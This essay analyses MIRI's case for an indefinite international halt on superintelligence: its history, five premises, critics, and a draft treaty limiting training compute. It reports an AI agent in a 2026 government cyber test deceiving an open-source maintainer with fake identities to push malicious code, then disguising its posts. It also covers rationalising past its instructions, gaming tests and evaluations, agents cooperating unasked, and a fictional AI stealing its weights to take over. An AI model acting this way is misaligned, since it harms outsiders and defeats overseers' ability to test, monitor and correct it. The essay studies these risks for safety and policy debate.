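# MIRI's case for an indefinite halt on superintelligence development and what could end it

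## What MIRI asks for and how it came to ask

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked for more than twenty years on AI systems more capable than people. Since 2023 it has asked governments to stop anyone from building them. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that its goal was "some international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI". The halt would have no set end date and would last until humanity's understanding of the subject has drastically changed and developers can keep such systems out of the hands of malicious or careless people. MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, and wrote in the same update that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

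### The terms

MIRI's position statement *The Problem* (2024) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares use a slightly less demanding definition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) quotes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, where an ASI is AI that exceeds every human at "almost every mental task". MIRI's demand refers to "smarter-than-human AI", which also covers somewhat weaker systems. MIRI treats the difference as minor because it expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence.

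Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend, including in situations its training did not cover. People in the field often talk about what an AI "wants", in the thin sense that a chess program wants to win. The program defends its pieces and lays traps, whatever goes on inside it.

As Kraus describes it, engineers train today's AI systems by arranging billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then using fairly simple optimisation algorithms to refine those numbers against trillions of words. This takes months. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the system behaves. Nobody can read them the way an engineer reads ordinary software line by line, and much of MIRI's worry starts there.

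Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications on numbers with a decimal point. One Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do roughly $10^{15}$ of them a second at a precision common in AI work. Ten thousand of these chips running flat out for a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) would get through

$$10^{15} \times 10^{4} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

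Real training runs get less out of the same hardware because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The unit matters for policy because governments can find and count chips much more easily than they can inspect ideas. In his *Written statement* to a US Senate forum, MIRI chief executive Malo Bourgon (2023) called computing power the main hard-to-obtain ingredient of recent AI progress.

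### From speeding AI up to giving up on alignment in time

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked properly into what he called the Friendly AI problem, decided he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 had turned the organisation towards what researchers now call alignment.

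For some years after that it mostly built an audience. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and morality led to LessWrong, the web forum where much of the argument over MIRI's views still takes place. In 2013 the institute took its present name and concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematics of what it means for a reasoner to have goals and act on them. Some of the problems sound like philosophy. One is how an agent should choose when it is part of the world it is reasoning about and can base its decisions on predictions of its own behaviour. Another is how it should reason when the truth is not among the hypotheses it can consider.

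By 2017, the money going into AI and the field's progress had led MIRI's leaders to think that smarter-than-human systems might arrive fairly soon. They moved most of their effort to a new, more engineering-heavy programme. It aimed, roughly, to find a way of building powerful AI that people could align and that didn't rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a model's weights during training. MIRI kept most of this work private.

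In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He could not say whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They were also moving too slowly for the time they thought they had left.

An outsider can't conclude much from the failure of MIRI's 2017 programme alone. It was one organisation's programme, mostly unpublished, in a year when all of MIRI spent about $7.4 million, and the person in charge did not know why it had failed. MIRI's leaders already had a low opinion of everyone else's alignment proposals before the failure and kept it afterwards, and the later case for a halt relies much more on that opinion than on the failure.

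After about a year of looking for other plans, Yudkowsky announced on 1 April 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but the pessimism was serious. In a passage that Kraus quotes, he wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". A reply on the same forum, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised the post as three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable strategy; that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival; and that "dying with dignity" is the right frame of mind for pursuing that aim.

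Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure. Moving from a 1 per cent chance to a 2 per cent chance roughly doubles the odds, as does moving from 50 per cent to 67, so the two steps are about equal in log odds. The post's idea of "dignity" therefore lets someone who thinks survival very unlikely treat a tiny improvement as a real achievement. The reply's author took the first two claims as given and still found the framing demotivating. None of the three claims involves governments.

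### The turn to governments

On 29 March 2023 an open letter called on AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and explained why in TIME the same day. He called for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

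Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He denied this in notes added over the next two days, saying he meant that states should accept some risk of another country's nuclear retaliation and that he still opposed first use. He also wrote that he did not think anyone would adopt the proposal, which he described as a last resort he had spent twenty years trying to avoid needing.

Bourgon, who had succeeded Soares as chief executive that autumn, turned the case into proposals for legislators in his Senate statement of 29 November 2023. The statement added scientific consensus as the test for going ahead, and a means of enforcement: a coalition led by the United States, whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI and would use export controls to keep advanced chips from countries outside it. Bourgon also listed smaller steps that a senator could support without believing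 that extinction is the likely outcome, among them a federal office able to license frontier AI development, compulsory testing for dangerous capabilities and a registry of advanced chips.

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update made the halt its official objective and is the best source for its reasons. Until shortly before then, MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution because the difficulties of an enforceable treaty were obvious. Its leaders then lost much of their remaining hope that anyone would find such a solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and made it seem more likely that somebody could build a world-destroying system with few or no new ideas.

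Meanwhile, the public had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. The article in TIME was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened the Senate forum by asking each guest for their probability of doom, and senators took notes.

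Neither shift was large. MIRI wrote that policy efforts of this kind were "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. It turned to policy because of that comparison, so a reason to think that technical research has a better chance would be a stronger objection than the argument that governments will probably never agree, which MIRI already accepts.

One commenter on the update argued that alignment might be solved suddenly, perhaps within ten years. The commenter guessed that only ten or twenty people had ever worked out original approaches to it, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they were all committed to the idea of absolute rest, until special relativity suddenly arrived. This argument weakens any inference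 that nobody can solve alignment because nobody has. It does much less to weaken the claim MIRI needs, that nobody will solve alignment before companies build superintelligence, since a breakthrough could also come too late. Elsewhere in the thread, someone replying from MIRI's side said that without that claim they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She accepted a short-term push on communications and policy, but thought that beyond the short term MIRI's comparative advantage was in research. She thought it should hire more empirical researchers to work on questions that regulators need answered, such as how to base safety standards on things that can be measured.

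Thiergart also disagreed about the audience. She wanted technical arguments, backed by experiments where possible, for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI labs, rather than philosophical arguments for the public. She expected more from winning over the labs and building an academic consensus than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

MIRI moved part of the way toward her position. In the April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart, of its communications staff, announced a new technical AI governance team, with Thiergart and Peter Barnett as its first members. The team would look for the limits of AI companies' own safety policies and answer requests for comment from bodies such as the EU and the US standards agency NIST. This was close to the regulatory research she had described, but broad public communication and policy change remained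 MIRI's top priorities.

Her forecast about regulation has held up reasonably well so far. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had told it the book had affected their thinking, but conceded that world leaders were still a long way from coordinating. It is impossible to know whether her own plan would have achieved more, because MIRI did not put its main effort into it.

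### The case since 2024

The later texts mostly sharpen the claim or present it to new readers. In its December 2024 end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that an extinction-scale catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. MIRI also reported that it had about $16 million in reserve, enough for a little over two years, and did not know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund advocacy.

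*The Problem* went onto MIRI's website that winter and onto LessWrong in August 2025. It added the full argument, a chain of premises that starts with the claim that there is no ceiling at human ability and ends with the need for an aggressive policy response. The book, which put the case to general readers, came out on 16 September 2025 and immediately became a bestseller. A long online supplement addressed objections. Yudkowsky did not mind that the title might put people off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

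Asterisk's hostile review, *More Was Possible*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of being persistently unable to change their minds in response to evidence. This is at best half right about MIRI, which reversed its founding purpose within about three years, abandoned its main research programme in 2020 and took up a political strategy it had previously thought close to hopeless. But since the early 2000s it has believed that a superintelligence will not be benevolent unless somebody works out how to make it so, and it has only grown more confident that nobody will manage this in time. The complaint has more force on this point, because MIRI has treated both its own failures and other people's successes in AI as grounds for more pessimism.

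In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft international agreement that turned the demand into articles states could negotiate. MIRI's summary of its position has also become broader since 2024. On its "About" page, MIRI now calls for the world "to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) restated the argument most recently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on the book's first anniversary in September 2026, and added a year of incidents to it. They report that AI agents inside OpenAI began breaking loose in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Failures like these are good evidence that developers cannot yet keep control of what they build, but weaker evidence for extinction, which depends on what a far more capable system would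 do.

Soares has not softened his view since. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (a 401(k) is an American retirement account), reported that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. His colleagues have not always agreed with one another about timelines. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on a different and milder question, when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median answer was nine years, and one researcher said fifty-two.

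## The argument that superintelligence must not be built yet

MIRI's researchers could differ by decades over when general AI would arrive and still want the same policy, because the case for a halt does not depend on a date. It has five premises:

1. AI will not stop at the human level, and may pass it soon.
2. Companies grow today's AIs and do not craft them, so nobody can set or read the goals the AIs end up with.
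3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would cause human extinction.
4. Humanity gets one try at aligning the first AI that could overpower it.
5. On the present course, the understanding that this try requires will not come in time.

MIRI divides the argument a little differently in *The Problem*, making goal-directed behaviour a separate step. The one-try claim comes from the book. Together, the five premises lead to the book's thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Doubt about any premise weakens that thesis, though it may not weaken the case for a halt much.

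### 1. AI will not stop at the human level

MIRI argues that once people find a way to make a computer do something, the computer usually ends up doing it faster and better than any person. Go programs took about a year to get from never having won a match against even the weakest professional to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

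Computers also have physical advantages over brains, which they would keep after AI matched people in general reasoning. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited how large the human brain could grow, but a company that wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. An AI that was good at AI research could also improve its own design, which would make it better at making further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an intelligence explosion.

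Go is an unusually easy case, though, because it has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can invent its own practice games and score them. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Kraus raises a similar doubt about how quickly even a superintelligence could advance science and invent new weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would simulate what it could, get far more out of existing data than people do, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Their reply is plausible for some fields and guesswork for others. The speed of experiments affects how soon AI would far surpass people much more than whether it would.

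MIRI does not claim to know how soon superintelligence will arrive. In *The Problem*, it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if this were still two decades away. It also expects AIs to be superhuman at some things and poor at others for a while, so AI's failures at easy tasks are weak evidence against the premise. Progress since then has favoured MIRI's view. In December 2025, Kraus noted that Sable, the fictional AI in the book, can already solve the Riemann hypothesis when its story begins, and he called this arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. A proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, arrived in November 2026.

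### 2. Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour. Engineers likewise know how to produce a model's weights but cannot interpret them. In their book, they describe this as "grown, not crafted".

Companies train AIs to succeed at tasks, and training on longer and harder tasks should favour systems that plan, persist and get round obstacles. Such systems would want things in the thin sense that a chess program wants to win. But training may reward something other than what executives think they are asking for, and the motives that form inside the AI may match neither. The AI may act on those motives in unforeseen ways once it has more power.

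The book relies heavily on an analogy with natural selection, which favoured people who survived and had children. Their descendants crave ice cream and Doritos. Nobody watching early humans could have predicted the contents of a modern supermarket from the rule that shaped those humans.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, criticized this analogy in a March 2023 LessWrong reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. He argued that evolution trained brains only indirectly, by shaping a genome that set up a reward system, which then trained the brain over a lifetime. In his view, only that lifetime of learning resembles AI training, and its results are not very mysterious. People eat ice cream, for example, find it rewarding and come to like it.

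Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs with AI, made much the same case against the book in an essay that the LessWrong user S.K. reposted with critical comments. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network, whereas evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns while it is alive. Mechanize therefore expects training to shape an AI's behaviour much more closely than evolution shaped the behaviour of animals. Its example is that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. answered that plenty of people raised to condemn extramarital sex have it anyway. Upbringing is good at shaping opinions but less good at shaping conduct when the opinion conflicts with something the person wants, and MIRI's worry is about conduct.

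Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of what goes on inside it, because companies kept training chatbots until they said friendly things. Mechanize objects that the same reasoning would justify suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone, which nobody does without a specific reason. The book's online supplement also offers examples of bad behaviour as evidence, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler. Mechanize's essay argues that because humans do all of these things, the examples fit human drives better than the alien ones the book predicts.

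### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

Mechanize also complained that the book's main chapter on misalignment contained almost no experiments. Much more evidence is now available, and some of the best came from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven of them could break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times, 43 of them with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute explained in its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, that it had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do.

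In ten of the runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

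The set-up was partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But it behaved similarly in other runs, where it had the instructions it needed.

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken real people for fictional ones, its behaviour would reflect a factual error and reveal little about its goals. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with a replay. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their history and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer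 was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model resume its task, with simulated tools and no internet connection, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when it resumed the task, it carried on attacking, including in all 25 replays that contained the full 16 statements. Adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK reduced this to 3 in 25. Of the seven models in this comparison, only Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never carried on attacking.

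The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training that could confirm this.

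Anthropic published its assessment on 23 October, the same day as AISI, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested.

This is strong evidence that developers cannot reliably set an AI's goals. Anthropic did not want a model that would deceive strangers to win an exercise, but training produced one whose answers about right and wrong were much better than its behaviour. The evidence on whether developers can read an AI's goals is more mixed. AISI's team could not have analysed the incident without the reasoning that models write out before they act. But in a similar case at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably have raised no alarm, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

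The incident gives much less support to the idea of alien purposes. Mythos 5 was trying to finish the job it had been given, and people also talk themselves into shortcuts. Mechanize could fairly add the incident to its list. The resemblance to humans may not be reassuring, since S.K. pointed out that human drives have led whole nations into genocide. The test covered only cybersecurity exercises and did not reveal any long-term plan of the model's own.

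### 3. The wrong goals would mean extinction

MIRI expects a superintelligence to kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goals, not out of hatred. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and without humans who might switch the AI off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. In their story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic. It then makes itself superintelligent, invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

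Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could have stopped Sable at many points. Companies could guard the weights better, and laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap, fast models could read everything a stronger AI writes and flag signs of plotting. There might also be billions of other capable AIs by then, some working for people who oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those AIs either, so the AIs could make a deal with each other that leaves humans out. Kraus thinks even imperfect alignment might prevent this.

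The July incident supports both sides in part. A software maintainer's ordinary caution was enough to stop Mythos 5, as Kraus would predict. But AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance where no technical barrier would have held. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The agents were sharing a task that humans had set, not conspiring against anyone, but nobody had asked them to cooperate.

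Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, separates two outcomes that this premise combines. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 per cent. Keeping humans alive would take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, so a very slight concern for them might be enough to make it do so. Someone who accepts premise 2 will doubt that training would produce concern for actual living people rather than for something that loosely resembles them. Even so, extinction is the weakest part of the premise. The claim that humans would permanently lose control is easier to defend, and governments would have nearly as much reason to prevent that outcome.

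### 4. The one-try claim

The book divides the development of AI into two periods, Before and After. In the Before period, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals. In the After period, an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, so the AI must never make one. Engineers can test their ideas only Before, but those ideas have to work on the first try After. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the greatest difficulty in aligning a superintelligence.

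Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compare building superintelligence to launching a space probe. Engineers can shake a probe, freeze it and run its software for months, but only the flight tests it fully, and nobody can reach it to repair it after launch. In 1999 NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software gave thruster data in pound-force seconds while another's expected newton-seconds, a mistake that a careful check on the ground would have caught. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that trusting an alignment method because it worked on weaker AIs is like trusting a spacecraft near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. They also draw comparisons with nuclear reactors, where a reaction can run away faster than operators can respond, and computer security, where a defence must hold against an opponent looking for a case its designers forgot. With superintelligence, that opponent could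 be the system the engineers are trying to make safe.

NASA investigated the loss of the orbiter and has since put several spacecraft into orbit around Mars, but MIRI argues that nobody would be left to investigate a failed superintelligence.

A little statistics shows why more testing does not close the gap by itself. Suppose that an AI misbehaves with probability $p$ in each test, and that engineers run $n$ independent tests without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

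$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so after 3,000 clean tests the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the AI misbehaves less than once in a thousand times. That holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations that matter. No test Before includes a situation in which the AI really could take over, and running three million more of them would not add one.

In a 2022 post on where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but rejected the claim that people cannot learn much about alignment from experiments and failures before that attempt. The claim he accepted is close to true by definition, because After begins at the point where a hostile AI would win. MIRI's conclusion also depends on the claim he rejected, and gradualists, who expect AI to improve by small steps, have concentrated their objections on it.

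Mechanize sees no reason to expect a sharp line between Before and After. Most technologies develop step by step, and people made cars and aircraft safer by watching what went wrong and fixing it. Mechanize expects AIs to pass through a long middle stretch between being powerless and being able to conquer the world, during which their makers can correct them. It places Microsoft in that stretch today, because nobody could easily shut Microsoft down and Microsoft could not easily wipe out humanity. It says OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of gradual correction, without any breakthrough in alignment. Kraus also finds no clear reason in the book for such a clean break. He guesses that the argument assumes a sudden jump in ability, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees.

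Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their supplement that the speed of AI development makes little difference. They compare building superintelligence to trying to enslave a brood of dragons, which would band together and roast their keepers once mature, however slowly they grew up. Mechanize objects that nobody knows anything about dragons. A better objection is that the analogy assumes the keepers can neither see nor change what the dragons are like while they are small. If the keepers can do both, slow growth helps a great deal.

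The dispute is mainly about whether an AI's faults are visible while it is weak. An AI that had its own plans and understood its position well would have every reason to behave until it could win. During the middle stretch, engineers would then see only the faults of systems too clumsy to hide them. Mythos 5 was one such system. It attacked when it had little chance of success and was caught, and several organisations learned a lot from the incident.

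Engineers can try to get around the problem by simulating After, putting a weak AI in a situation where misbehaving seems to work and watching what it does. The test depends on the AI believing the situation is real, and AIs are getting harder to fool. Järviniemi and colleagues followed up their replays by testing eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where the models could attack people outside an exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. But in its written reasoning, Astra described the results it was seeing as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its behaviour may reveal little about what it would do in a real situation.

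Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver the malicious code in only 0.3 per cent of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. A gradualist would call this a success for watching, correcting and trying again, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI's team could not tell how much of the improvement came from better goals and how much from the models guessing that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

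The trend has continued. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's own audit found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour.

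Anthropic has also acknowledged that a sharp break is possible. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The report rated it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown, partly on the grounds that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. Nobody could assume that about a superintelligence.

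The gradualists are right that weaker systems give practice and warning, as the July incident did. MIRI has the stronger argument about how much a clean record is worth, because the newest models' good results have become harder to interpret. Neither point shows how much of the lessons from weaker systems would carry over to one that could defeat humanity. Knowing that would require a theory of why an alignment method works, which is why MIRI puts so much weight on understanding.

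Gradual progress could also be dangerous. Christiano has argued for years that AI will improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky expects. Yet at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years, Forbes Australia reported. He was concerned that training rewards high scores more than real help and that models are learning to game the grading. AISI's researchers suspect something similar of Mythos 5.

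### 5. The understanding will not come in time

The last premise is a forecast about which will come first, superintelligence or the ability to align it. The book argues that aligning a superintelligence is far beyond humanity's current knowledge and skill. It acknowledges progress in research on the insides of AI models, but says that seeing a problem doesn't mean being able to fix it.

Kraus objects that society in the book's scenario is oblivious to the danger. Sable's makers do no serious safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it just as carelessly, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus expects job losses, scams and other visible trouble to alarm people long before superintelligence arrives, and thinks that alarm could lead governments to act. The reply in the supplement is that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says assessing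 that claim would need its own book. He also hopes AI systems will speed up alignment research, but Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI able to do this unaided would already be too dangerous to trust.

Real institutions have so far done better than the fictional ones. AISI contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it, published an account a week later and began tightening its controls. But when its researchers published their analysis almost three months after the incident, they could still offer only a hypothesis about the cause. By then Anthropic had already released newer models, and Mythos 5.2 followed within three weeks. One case cannot prove a forecast, but this investigation was well resourced and had the developer's cooperation, and it still did not keep up with the release schedule. Explaining the incident is also a much easier problem than aligning a superintelligence.

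The premise could turn out to be false if a theoretical advance comes quickly or superintelligence takes much longer than the companies expect. MIRI's confidence is a judgement about likelihoods, and other well-informed people judge them differently.

### If the risk is only 10 per cent

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, once suggested that if he were advising governments he would give a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. MIRI quotes this in *The Problem*, along with a later remark in which he put the risk above 50 per cent. It takes only moderate doubt about each premise to arrive at the lower figure. Someone who thinks each of the five is 63 per cent likely, given the ones before it, gets

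$$0.63^5 \approx 0.10.$$

Someone can disagree with MIRI about what will probably happen and still want a halt. Kraus thinks the book's thesis is unproven, but says even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. S.K. similarly gives the example of an AI with a 20 per cent chance of causing genocide and an 80 per cent chance of creating utopia, and would not build it until the chance of genocide was negligible.

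The reasoning compares the risk of building now, $r_0$, with the risk of building after a halt, $r_1$. A halt is worth its cost if

$$(r_0 - r_1) \times \text{what extinction would destroy} > \text{what the delay would cost}.$$

With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10 per cent risk of human extinction amounts to 830 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if an aligned superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, a halt that removed the whole risk could last about 14 years before the lives lost to the delay equalled the expected deaths it averted. If the halt only cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5, it could last about 7 years.

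These figures are crude and count only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, while a delay would only postpone the benefits to them, so anyone who gives future people much weight will accept a far longer halt. So will anyone who doubts that superintelligence would end death. Someone who does neither can support a halt of several years at 10 per cent but oppose one that lasts for generations.

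Someone who puts the chance of failure at 10 per cent thinks that developers will probably learn enough in time. This version of the argument therefore replaces premise 5, MIRI's forecast, with the weaker claim that they might not and that more time would improve the odds. The argument still needs the one-try claim, at least in the form that Christiano accepts. If people could recover from a failed superintelligence, a 10 per cent chance of failure would be an ordinary engineering risk, and the sensible course would be to build it, watch it and repair any faults.

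If disaster is nearly certain under every policy except a halt, as MIRI forecasts, the alternatives hardly need comparing. If the chance is only 10 per cent, as in the weaker claim, they do need comparing, because licensing, compulsory testing or a slower pace might remove most of the risk while giving up much less than a halt would.

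## What would be stopped, and why at once and everywhere

How much a halt would give up, compared with licensing or compulsory testing, depends on what it would stop. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a long commentary. The treaty is narrower than MIRI's call "to stop AI development altogether", because it would let most existing uses of AI continue.

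### What the draft agreement covers

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that could act only when both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and other countries would join over time. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the rules limit things that inspectors can count, starting with the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

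| FLOP used in training | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ | Nothing |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Advance report, and approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Ban |
| Above $10^{23}$, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Ban |

Before starting a training run in the monitored band, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. It could use only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also make exceptions for uses such as medical models and self-driving cars, even above the ceiling.

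Older models get a stricter limit because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and released the weights of many. Governments can't recall weights that anyone may have copied, but they can stop people from improving the models with large amounts of further training.

Training on this scale needs thousands of specialised chips, so the draft controls AI mainly through hardware. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips into a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Large data centres could keep their locations and owners but would have inspectors and cameras on site. Owners of smaller clusters covered by the rule might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them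 remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly to fit the training limits. At a realistic speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second per chip, 16 hidden chips would reach the monitoring threshold in

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about a week. They would need two years to reach the ceiling. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach it in under three hours, so occasional visits to a large site would be useless, and the draft requires continuous monitoring there.

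The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise let smaller and smaller runs produce the same model. The restrictions cover training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper, ways of splitting a run across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. A ban would also cover teaching, publishing and funding the work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal, and people could keep using existing chatbots.

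Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, a member state could sabotage a forbidden project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the facility. That state would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not take territory. The other members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. These terms put Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal about airstrikes into a treaty and add conditions.

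### How low the ceiling is

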